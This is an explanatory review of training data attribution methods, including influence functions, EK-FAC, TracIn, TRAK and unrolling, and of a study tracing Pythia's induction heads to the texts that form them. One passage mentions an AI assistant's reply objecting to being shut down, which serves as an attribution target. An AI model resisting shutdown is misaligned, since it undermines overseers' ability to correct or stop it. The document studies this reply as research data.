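Adding one more copy of *z* changes *f* by about *I*/*N*, and removing *z* changes it by about −*I*/*N*. *f* can be any differentiable quantity, such as the loss on a test sentence, the log-probability of an answer or a measure of how well one attention head performs its task.

The meaning of an influence's sign depends on the choice of *f* and on the paper's convention. If *f* is a loss, a helpful example has negative influence, because giving it more weight lowers the loss. If *f* is a score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, a helpful example has positive influence. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) drop the minus sign because they estimate the effect of removing an example, so a helpful example scores positive even though their *f* is a loss. *Explaining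 Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) keeps the effect of adding weight but reverses the sign of the loss, so a helpful example also scores positive.

### How curvature can reverse a ranking

A model with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the training loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and *f*, the loss on a test sentence, has gradient (1, 1).

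| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Dot product with the target gradient | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| The same, divided by curvature | 2/4 + 0.5/1 = 1.0 | 0.5/4 + 1/1 = 1.125 |

A matters more by the plain dot product, but B matters more after the correction, because most of A's gradient lies along the steep parameter, which hardly moves. The influence on the test loss is −1.0 for A and −1.125 for B, so both examples help. With 1,000 training examples, one more copy of B would lower the test loss by about 0.0011. If *f* were a score with the same gradient, both examples would do harm by lowering it.

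Real networks have many directions with almost no curvature, and dividing by a number close to zero gives very large scores. Researchers therefore add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping can also change the ranking. In this example, B leads A by 0.92 to 0.87 when λ = 0.25, but A leads B by 0.65 to 0.60 when λ = 1. More damping brings the ranking closer to that of the plain dot product. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which would be 0.25 here.

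### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). They start from the Gauss-Newton Hessian *G*, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. Unlike *H*, *G* never has negative curvature.

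EK-FAC uses the structure of a layer's gradient. A layer multiplies an input vector *a* by a weight matrix to get an output vector *s*. For one token, the gradient for each weight is one entry of *a* times one entry of the gradient with respect to *s*, written *g* here. The approximation then has four steps:

1. Treat different layers as unrelated, so that each has its own block of curvature.
2. Treat *a* and *g* as independent. The block then splits into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients:

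$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

3. Compute the eigenvectors of the two matrices. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, gives one direction in the layer's parameter space.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions, and use it as the curvature there. This is the eigenvalue correction. Without it, the method is plain K-FAC.

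To divide a gradient by the curvature, EK-FAC rotates it into these directions, divides each component by the curvature in that direction plus λ, and rotates the result back. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores 21 million numbers, about five times as many as the layer has weights.

An older approach approximates the division over many iterations. It can take thousands for every target, and each iteration needs at least as much compute as a gradient. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate and, with several targets, orders of magnitude faster. The fourth step may matter less than the first three, since Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from it and used plain K-FAC.

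Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP layers and treated the attention weights as fixed, so their method leaves out the weights that make up an induction head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* adapts the method by computing gradients and curvature for the parameters of one head.

### TracIn: adding up gradient products

Other methods avoid the Hessian or the assumption of a trained optimum, and each gives up something in return. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the loss on a test example during training. One step of gradient descent on *z*, with learning rate η, changes the test loss by about −η times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up these reductions over saved checkpoints gives

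$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

TracIn doesn't require training to have finished, and it can use checkpoints from the period when a behaviour develops. But it counts only each step's immediate effect and ignores how later training changes that effect. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are instead trained with optimisers such as Adam that rescale each parameter's gradient.

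The checkpoint version of TracIn gives two identical texts the same score even if the model read one early and the other late, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). That makes it a better estimate of a text's average effect over possible data orders, but a worse record of a particular run. Many researchers use only the last checkpoint to save computation, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). Using only the last checkpoint removes TracIn's main advantage for studying a head that formed in the first 1% of training.

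### TRAK: random projections

*TRAK* (2023) keeps a curvature correction but compresses the gradients first. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector φ, then computes the curvature from these short vectors. In the form given in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the score of training example *i* for a target *z*′ is

$$\tau_i = \phi(z')^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(z_i)\, Q_i$$

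Each row of Φ is the compressed gradient of one training example, and *Q*ᵢ is larger for examples that the model predicts badly. For a model with 300 million weights and compressed vectors of 1,024 numbers, the random matrix would take up more than a terabyte, so the software generates its entries as it needs them.

Compressing *d* dimensions to *k* can hide the examples that matter. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the score of a truly related example shrinks in proportion to *k*/*d*, while the paper's upper limit on the scores of unrelated examples shrinks only with the square root of *k*/*d*. If *k*/*d* is 1/10,000, the related example's score falls by a factor of 10,000 but the limit falls only by a factor of 100, so random noise can exceed the signal.

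TRAK did poorly in a large search by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They looked for sentences that state a given fact and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if such a sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 when searching about 300 sentences, but 0.001 when searching 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues mostly blame parts of TRAK other than its random projections, including the lack of normalisation, and their own method also uses random projections.

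### Unrolling: following the whole run

Unrolling differentiates through every step of training. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) put an adjustable weight on one training example in each update and ask how the final parameters depend on that weight. The example shifts the parameters at each step whose batch includes it, and every later step changes that shift.

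The two-parameter example shows how this relates to the other methods. Suppose that training uses gradient descent on the whole dataset with a learning rate of 0.1, and that the curvature and the examples' gradients stay constant. An example with extra weight adds a small push at every step, and each later step shrinks the accumulated shift by a factor of 1 − 0.1*h* in a direction with curvature *h*. After *T* steps, one multiplies each component of the gradient not by 1/*h* but by

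$$\frac{1 - (1 - 0.1h)^T}{h}$$

The resulting scores, again without the minus sign, depend on how long training lasts.

| Steps | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.125 |

After one step, the scores are the dot products times the learning rate. With unlimited training, they equal the influence function's scores. A has the higher score for the first 13 steps, and B does after that. For a model in the middle of training, whether A or B matters more therefore depends on how many steps it has taken.

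Exact unrolling requires storing the parameters from every step after the example appeared, which is impossible for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues propose an approximation, SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the statistics of the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Their experiments used six checkpoints. SOURCE can account for the learning rate schedule, the optimiser and the stage at which an example appeared.

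The assumption that each segment is constant is least plausible when gradients change fastest, which is probably while induction heads form. Shorter segments would help, but they need more checkpoints than Pythia has for that period.

### From a sample of the data to a whole corpus

Even when curvature takes little compute, influence functions require the gradient of every candidate text, which for a full corpus takes about as much compute as pre-training. Grosse and colleagues reduced this either by keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the target, or by computing each training gradient once and using it for many targets. Word filtering misses any influence between texts that share few words, so for most of their analysis they searched at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, about 5 billion tokens in all.

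The larger the model, the less the influential texts resembled the target's wording. One target was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. The top sequences for an 810-million-parameter model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. The top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely, and a story about a man dying of thirst.

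In eight cases that Grosse and colleagues examined closely, no single training sequence had much influence on the model's reply. The estimated effect of a sequence on the log-probability of the whole reply never exceeded 1 nat and rarely exceeded 0.1. Influence was still unevenly distributed. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the target.

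Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web pages with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then scored every passage for its influence on the model's handling of about 5,400 factual statements. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature, and scales all gradients to the same length. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

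They checked whether each top-ranked passage states the fact. They also tested whether the passage affects the model by taking one further training step on it and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 0.687 | 0.83% |
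| Gecko, which compares text embeddings | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Gradient dot product, with equal lengths | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Word matching is better than gradients at finding text that states a fact, but worse at finding text that changes the model's answer. The influential passages often supply only part of the information. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. The word-matching and gradient rankings became more alike as models grew and trained for longer.

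Scaling gradients to the same length made by far the biggest difference. Without it, long, irrelevant passages ranked highest because they have large gradients. The two dot-product rows already include a simple correction for each parameter's typical gradient size, so the table doesn't show that curvature is unimportant. In the two-parameter example, scaling the gradients to the same length is enough on its own to rank B above A, by 0.95 to 0.86.

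Gradient methods have an advantage in the training-step test, because a gradient product predicts what one training step will do. The test also starts from the finished model, so it measures the effect of training on the text again, which may differ from the text's effect when the model first learned the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that some very common facts have weak gradients at the final checkpoint because the model learned them early.

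They also found that some irrelevant passages rank highly because they repeat the same words many times, and small contributions add up over a passage. This is a particular problem for research on induction heads. We would expect repetitive text to build these heads, but it may also rank highly just because it repeats words, so the ranking needs to be checked by retraining.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extended influence functions for attention heads to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the compute needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. It did not retrain these larger models to check the rankings.

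### The objection from unfinished training

The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of its loss. Language models stop training well before reaching one, and induction heads form even earlier, while the loss is still falling fast. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss "important nonlinear training phenomena such as the formation of complex circuits".

Influence functions can give the wrong sign in the earlier toy model, where an ability depends on the product of two strengths *a* and *b*. On the plateau, when both strengths are 0.01, the curvature of the loss is about −1 in the direction that raises both together. Dividing by this negative curvature reverses the sign of the influence estimate, so an example that raises both strengths would appear to lower them.

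Damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian prevent this reversal. In the toy model, the Gauss-Newton curvature in the same direction is only 0.0002, so with a damping of 0.1 the score has the right sign. But the score is almost the same as a plain dot product, and it doesn't reflect how a small early change grows during training. Raising both strengths by 0.001 at the start raises them by about 0.04 at time 4.1, when the loss is falling steeply, and by almost nothing once training is complete. Only a method that follows the rest of training could capture both this growth and its later disappearance.

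Another reply is that influence functions answer a different question, and answer it well. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas an influence function describes a change from the trained ones.
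- Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- The model has not finished training, so further training would change it even with the same data.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The division by curvature is only approximate.

The first three accounted for most of the gap in every task they tried, from regression to language modelling. The last two, which are errors in the usual sense, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues therefore define a target that leaves out the first three, the proximal Bregman response function:

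$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) + \varepsilon\, L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$$

Here θ_s is the current parameters, and *D*ᵢ measures how far the model's prediction on example *i* has moved from its prediction at θ_s. With ε = 0, the current parameters minimise this expression whether or not training has finished, so the derivation is valid and gives the same formula as before, with *G* + λ*I* in place of *H*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

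Influence functions match this target closely. Grosse and colleagues also validated EK-FAC against it, including on a language model with 810 million parameters, but did not test whether the target reflects what happens in training. Bae, Ng and colleagues see an advantage in leaving out the third part, since a change caused by longer training is unrelated to the missing example.

This local reading defends the method well, but it narrows what a score can establish about a circuit. An influence score computed at the end of training estimates which texts would strengthen or weaken an induction head that already exists. A score computed at a checkpoint while the head is forming estimates which texts would push its formation further at that moment. Neither estimates which texts the head needed in order to form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* addresses this by scoring data from the period when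 the heads form and then retraining, while other work tracks how influence changes from one stage of training to the next.

### How well do the scores predict retraining?

Removing one example usually changes a model less than a new random seed does, so researchers mostly test groups of examples. To compute the linear datamodeling score, they draw random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up its examples' influence scores to predict the target, then train a model on the subset and measure the target. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values. Bae, Lin and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained between 5 and 100 models on each, or at least 500 training runs for one evaluation. SOURCE predicted the results better than the existing methods they compared it with, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages.

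Hundreds of retraining runs are impractical for large language models, and the evidence for these models is thinner and more mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Even modest checks take a lot of compute. Validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

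Sindlinger and colleagues found a test that needs less compute by choosing behaviours with a known source. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences their filters identified as containing a particular grammatical construction. For words like "anymore" that usually need a negation, this reduced accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The removed sentences were therefore important as a group, and a good attribution method should rank them highly for the original model.

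How often it did so depended on the construction. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked texts came from the removed set. The figure was at most 51% for words like "anymore" and for certain questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% in a model trained on a mixed corpus and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient products without curvature correction were consistently the weakest. BM25 found the right sentences for reflexives every time, probably because it only has to match the word.

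Many of the other top-ranked texts were still relevant. A sentence with no reflexive, like "the boy hurt his knee", could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Low precision might therefore mean that the scores are wrong, or that the model learned from indirect evidence. To find out which, one would have to retrain the model without the top-ranked texts themselves, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not do. They also used only one random seed.

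The results also depended on the choice of target. These figures come from comparing a text's influence on the correct sentence with its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence, the rankings for reflexives and for words like "anymore" were no longer good enough to find the construction. The loss on a sentence depends on its topic, vocabulary and style, so texts can influence it for reasons unrelated to the behaviour of interest. The same problem arises when choosing a target for an induction head, since many texts can make repeated tokens more likely without changing how the head works.

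## How can a single attention head be traced to training examples?

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (ICML 2026), Chen, Luo and Pan change an ordinary influence function in two ways. Their version estimates each training text's effect on how well one attention head does its job, instead of on the loss on a test sentence, and it counts only changes to that head's own weights. They then retrain the model without the top-ranked texts, or with extra copies of them, to see whether the head forms later or sooner.

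### The procedure

The method has six steps:

1. Find the head with a metric, such as the prefix-matching score.
2. Isolate the head's parameters, which are its query, key, value and output matrices.
3. Define a probe function and a set of artificial texts on which to measure it.
4. Choose the window of training in which the head forms.
5. Score every training sequence in that window by its influence on the probe function.
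6. Retrain the model over the window with the top-ranked sequences deleted or duplicated.

For induction heads, the metric is the average prefix-matching score on 100 random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each written out twice. With sequences this short, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.05. The metric covers only where the head attends, so the probe function has to cover copying as well. Each probe text is a random sequence that contains the tokens A and B and ends with a second A, and the probe function is the average log-probability of B as the next token:

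$$f_{\text{ind}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P_\theta\big(B^{(m)} \mid x^{(m)}\big)$$

Here *x*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the *m*-th probe text. This definition is from the January 2026 preprint; the conference version appears to use the head's direct contribution to the logit of B instead. For previous-token heads, the probe function is the average attention that the head pays to the preceding token in random text.

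Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show the heads forming, so Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the four smallest models from scratch. They kept the official settings and data order but saved checkpoints more often. In each model they chose one induction head and one previous-token head.

| Model | Induction head | Window (steps) | Previous-token head | Window (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
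| Pythia 14M | L3.H3 | 1,000–1,999 | L2.H2 | 0–1,199 |
| Pythia 31M | L4.H3 | 0–1,199 | L3.H0 | 0–1,099 |
| Pythia 70M | L4.H3 | 0–999 | L3.H3 | 0–899 |
| Pythia 160M | L5.H10 | 0–799 | L4.H10 | 0–699 |

In every model, the previous-token head is one layer below the induction head and its window ends earlier, as expected if the induction head reads the previous-token head's output. The windows also end earlier in larger models. This seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that size has no significant effect on when induction heads begin to form. It is weak evidence, though, because each window follows one head in one run and ends near the top of the rise, not at its onset.

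The window is meant to open when the score rises above its early level of about 0.1 and close when it reaches 0.4 to 0.5. However, three of the four induction windows begin at step 0, so they also include the flat period before the rise. In Pythia 70M, the score was only 0.30 when the window closed.

The induction windows contain 0.8 to 1.2 million sequences, or about 1.7 to 2.5 billion tokens. Chen, Luo and Pan scored every sequence because a random sample might miss rare but important texts.

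### The formula

For a head *h* and a training sequence *z*, the score is

$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_h f_{\text{probe}}^\top\, \hat{H}_h^{-1}\, \nabla_h L(z)$$

where ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the head's parameters alone, and *Ĥ*ₕ is the estimated curvature of the training loss in those parameters. *L*(*z*) is still the ordinary training loss, averaged over the whole sequence. A text therefore does not need to resemble the probe texts to score highly. Its gradient only has to push the head's weights in a direction that improves the probe.

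The probe function is a measure of success, so a positive score means that giving the text more weight should strengthen the head.

Restricting the gradients to one head treats every other parameter in the model as fixed. In Pythia 160M, this leaves about 197,000 of the 160 million weights. It also makes the scores specific to the head, because they don't count improvements to the prediction of B that a text makes through other parts of the model.

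The curvature needs special treatment because EK-FAC, the approximation described earlier, is designed for layers that multiply an input by a matrix. An attention score instead depends on the product of a query and a key. Chen, Luo and Pan stack the query and key matrices and treat them as one larger layer, since both read the same residual stream. The curvature estimate then includes the way that the gradients for queries and keys vary together, which it would miss if the two matrices were separate. The value and output matrices get a block each, and the score of an induction head is the sum of three parts:

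$$I_{\text{ind}}(z) = I_{QK}(z) + I_V(z) + I_O(z)$$

For a previous-token head, they use only the first part, because its probe measures attention.

Adding the three scores assumes that interactions between the blocks are negligible, which is doubtful while a head is still forming. In clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues, matching and copying delayed each other's learning. A text that slightly improves both may therefore help more than the sum of its scores suggests.

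The published algorithm is cheap for an influence method because most of the work happens once. It estimates the curvature from a subset of the training data, computes the gradient of the probe, and multiplies the two to get a single vector:

$$v = \hat{H}_h^{-1}\, \nabla_h f_{\text{probe}}, \qquad I_h(z) = -v \cdot \nabla_h L(z)$$

After that, each training sequence needs only its own gradient and one dot product. All the training and evaluation in the study took about 800 GPU-hours.

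The algorithm takes one set of model parameters as input and uses it to score every sequence. As with the checkpoint version of TracIn, identical texts from steps 100 and 700 therefore get the same score, regardless of what each contributed when the model trained on it.

### The two examples again

Examples A and B from the earlier two-parameter model show how the restriction to one head changes a ranking. The training loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. A has the gradient (2, 0.5) and B has (0.5, 1). Suppose now that *f* is a probe function with the gradient (−1, −1), so that lowering either parameter improves the head's performance. If only the second parameter belongs to the head, the scores are

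$$I_h(A) = -(-1) \times \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.5, \qquad I_h(B) = -(-1) \times \frac{1}{1} = 1.0$$

| Parameters counted | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 1.125 |
| Only the second | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Only the first | 0.5 | 0.125 |

B has a slightly larger effect than A when both parameters are counted. B's effect is twice A's for a head that contains the second parameter, but A's is four times B's for a head that contains the first. Two texts with similar effects on the whole model can therefore rank in opposite orders for different heads.

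Chen, Luo and Pan compared the three strongest induction heads in Pythia 14M with three heads that do not do induction. The induction heads shared most of their top-ranked texts with each other, but far fewer with the other three heads. Retraining with texts chosen for one induction head also changed the scores of the other induction heads. The method therefore traces the induction mechanism to its training texts more than it traces one particular head. The smaller overlap between the two groups is good evidence that the method does not just select texts with a high loss.

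### Deleting and duplicating the top-ranked texts

For the retraining tests, Chen, Luo and Pan mostly selected the top 8% to 10% of sequences in each window. In Pythia 14M, the top 10% accounted for about half of the total influence. To delete a sequence, they left it in its batch but masked its gradient, so the model did not learn from it and the number of updates stayed the same. To duplicate the selected sequences, they inserted a copy of each at a chosen step. Control runs deleted or inserted the same number of random sequences.

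The selected share varied. For the induction head in Pythia 160M, the researchers duplicated 100,000 sequences, which is 12% of the window and slightly above the paper's stated limit of 10%. For the previous-token head in the same model, they deleted only 10,000, or about 1.4%.

Deleting the top-ranked sequences weakened or delayed both kinds of head in all four models, while deleting random sequences had almost no effect. Duplicating the top-ranked sequences made the heads form sooner than inserting random ones did. In separate runs with Pythia 14M that inserted 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 sequences, inserting more sequences had a larger effect. The opposite effects of deletion and duplication, and their growth with the amount of text, are the study's strongest evidence that the ranking finds texts that influence how the heads form.

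The effects are harder to quantify because Chen, Luo and Pan present most of them as curves. In Pythia 14M, the interventions changed no head's prefix-matching score by more than about 0.1. For comparison, the unmodified run ended the window with an induction score of 0.43. In Pythia 160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose, so a single head's score there can be a misleading measure of how much induction the whole model does.

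All these runs kept Pythia's original random seeds and data order. This makes each comparison cleaner, but the runs don't show how much the effects would vary with other initial weights or another data order. In a related test in Pythia 14M, replacing the influential sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with random ones and replacing them with influential sequences from other steps gave results more than three standard errors apart.

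### Faster or slower, but not whether

In most cases, the runs with deleted and duplicated texts ended at similar induction scores, so the selected texts changed how fast the head formed but apparently not whether it formed. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that whether the head eventually forms depends on the whole training distribution. Elsewhere they call the selected texts "necessary for circuit development", which is too strong if the head reaches a similar score without them. The plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* on the conference website is more accurate because it claims control over the circuits' "emergence rate".

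The earlier two-part toy model would also predict a change in speed, because having less useful text during the plateau only delays the drop in the loss. The deletion experiment leaves about 90% of the text in place, including many repeated phrases that ranked below the cutoff, so the head still has plenty to learn from. Şahin and colleagues intervened much more broadly by removing the training signal from every repeated pair, and their model was still far worse at copying after 5,000 steps.

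The interventions also affected in-context learning, which Chen, Luo and Pan measured with a version of the token-loss difference on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The benefit of longer context and the induction score both fell when they deleted the influential texts and rose when they duplicated them. They take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they allow for hidden confounders. One likely confounder is that the intervention changes what the whole model learns from, so it could improve predictions late in the context through MLPs or other heads. Disabling the target head in each retrained model would show how much of the improvement depends on it.

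### The early drop in Pythia 70M and 160M

When Chen, Luo and Pan duplicated the influential texts in the two larger models, the induction scores fell, then rose faster than usual. They call the drop a characteristic sign of accelerated emergence and refer to an appendix for the explanation.

The appendix does not support this reading. It follows an unmodified run of Pythia 14M to step 3,000 and shows that the score fluctuates slightly after step 2,000, once the head has formed. The drop that needs explaining occurs in other models, before the head has fully formed, and only after a large insertion of unusual text.

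The insertion itself is a more plausible cause. At 1,024 sequences per update, the 100,000 extra sequences fill about 98 consecutive updates with only top-ranked text. Much of this text is highly repetitive, so the model suddenly trains on data very different from usual. Spreading the same copies over 500 steps would make them only about one sixth of the text in that period. Chen, Luo and Pan tried both schedules in Pythia 14M, and for natural text, spreading the copies out always worked better. They suggest that a concentrated burst causes an "optimization shock".

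A shock would also explain the drop in the larger models. The random insertions would not reveal it, because a burst of random text resembles ordinary training data. Alternatively, other heads may have taken over part of the head's function, as happened elsewhere in Pythia 160M. Spreading out the insertions in Pythia 70M and 160M and tracking every head would distinguish the two explanations. If the drop then disappeared, it would be a side effect of the insertion schedule.

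### Would any repetitive text do as well?

Random text is a weak control here. If repetition builds induction heads, a simple program that searches for repeated phrases would also beat random selection, and gradients and curvature would be unnecessary. One of several further checks in the appendices to the conference version of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* addresses this problem directly.

For that check, Chen, Luo and Pan inserted texts that contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the top-ranked texts, but chose them without using the influence scores. They also matched the texts for domain and for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are. The influence-ranked texts still had the largest effect, so the method does more than count short repeats.

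This answers only part of the objection. Many top-ranked texts repeat long strings, and texts matched on repeated pairs and triples may still differ in how long the repeated strings are and how far apart they occur. A program could easily rank sequences by those properties too, or by how much a standard compression program shrinks them. The fairest comparison would use the most repetitive 10% of the window by such a measure, in both the deletion and duplication experiments. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a search that takes little compute would do as well as the influence scores.

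The other checks concern the probe and the metric:

- **Attention-only probe.** Replacing the probe function with a prefix-matching score, which ignores copying, made the selected texts less effective.
- **Different seeds.** Ranking the texts again with other random seeds gave mostly the same top texts. This tests the stability of the ranking, not of the retraining.
- **Effect of disabling the head.** In Pythia 14M, the researchers gave the model a random triple A B C followed later by A B, and measured how much the logit of C fell when they set the head's output to zero. This measure put the different runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score did.

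Texts that improve copying could also speed up matching, which may explain the result for the attention-only probe. Matching only lowers the loss once the head does something useful with what it finds, and Singh and colleagues found that supplying copying from the start shortened the wait for the rest of the induction head. The result is surprising at first because the experiment judges success by attention, so one would expect the texts that most improve attention to do best.

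### Effects that pass through other heads

Some texts may help an induction head mainly by training the previous-token head it depends on. The method does not count this indirect effect. The two-parameter model shows how much the omission can matter.

Suppose that the first parameter belongs to a previous-token head and the second to the induction head. Each head is more useful when the other improves, which one can represent by adding an interaction to the curvature:

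$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the induction head's parameter alone, the scores are still 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. With both parameters free to change, they are

$$I(A) = \frac{2.5 + 4}{3} \approx 2.17, \qquad I(B) = \frac{1.5 + 4.5}{3} = 2.0$$

A now ranks above B, although A scores far below B on the induction head alone. Most of A's gradient acts on the previous-token head, and improving that head makes improvements to the induction head useful too.

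One could partly fix this by applying the induction probe to the weights of the previous-token head. That would identify texts that help induction through the earlier head, but it would still miss the interaction, because the curvature approximation treats different layers as unrelated. Chen, Luo and Pan ranked and tested texts for previous-token heads, but their probe measures only attention to the previous token. A simple further experiment would delete the texts that rank highest for the previous-token head and test whether this also delays the formation of the induction head.

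### What the retraining tests cover

The retraining tests cover two well-understood kinds of head, in models with at most 160 million parameters, during the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. For OLMo-2 1B and 7B, Chen, Luo and Pan ranked the training texts but did not test the rankings by retraining. The top-ranked texts look plausible for induction heads because they contain repeated templates and lists. The conference version also ranks texts for two features in Pythia 70M, again without retraining. These features come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's activations into more interpretable parts.

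Features pose a further difficulty because the paper's general recipe assigns each one the autoencoder's encoder and decoder weights. Those weights are not part of the language model, and researchers normally train them after the language model, on its activations. Their gradients therefore cannot directly show how pre-training produced the activity that the feature describes.

The method also requires researchers to know what the head does before they look for its training texts. A probe for an induction head is easy to write because the head's job has an exact definition. Writing one would be harder for L8.H9 in Pythia 160M, which suppresses the repeated name in sentences about Mary and John. That head did almost nothing on the task until step 2,000, so a researcher studying an earlier checkpoint would not know to choose it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tries to avoid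 this requirement by tracing a learned description of the model's behaviour in terms of sparse autoencoder features, instead of a circuit researchers have already identified.

The same kind of intervention that works for induction heads may not work elsewhere. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, researchers used influence functions to find training examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters after deleting 2.5% of the examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak, inconsistent, and sometimes in the wrong direction, and varying the weights did not make them more orderly.

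Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a much larger effect than rewriting answers in random ones, so the scores had identified useful examples even though reweighting them did little. Deletion and duplication worked better for attention heads, possibly because the pre-training study changed a larger share of the data, measured a single mechanism instead of a broad behaviour, and intervened while that mechanism was forming.

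## Which texts build induction heads, and are they needed?

The texts that contribute most to forming an induction head often look like junk or machine-readable data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan show examples from the top 0.1% of their ranking for Pythia 14M.

| Kind of text | Example | What repeats |
|---|---|---|
| XML | A settings file listing colours | Long encoded strings, almost identical from one colour to the next |
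| Code | A short PHP class | Variable names such as "$subject" |
| Compiler output | Assembly code with scrambled names | Each long name, several times within a few lines |
| LaTeX | A question about topology | Technical terms and symbols |
| Database rows | Law courses at a Romanian university | Almost the whole row |
| Meaningless text | "AczgAczgAczg…" | The same four letters |

The LaTeX example is ordinary mathematical prose that repeats a few terms, so a text can rank near the top without extreme repetition. Chen, Luo and Pan say that the most repetitive texts come mainly from LaTeX and XML. The Pile contains a lot of LaTeX and code, so to know whether they are over-represented, one would have to compare their share of the top-ranked texts with their share of the whole window.

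In the larger OLMo-2 models, the top texts include lists of episode titles that differ only in their number, and alphabetical word lists such as "embassy embattled embedded". Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that larger models respond to more abstract repetition. But OLMo-2 also differs from Pythia in its training data and tokenizer, and words that share a beginning may share a token. Comparing the top texts of Pythia 14M and 160M would be a fairer test of the effect of size.

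### How a meaningless string trains the head

Suppose the tokenizer splits "Aczg" into A, cz and g, and the string repeats to fill a training sequence of 2,048 tokens. Every token from the fifth on, or 2,044 of the 2,048, completes a pair that has already occurred in the sequence. In ordinary text from the Pile, about 32% of tokens do.

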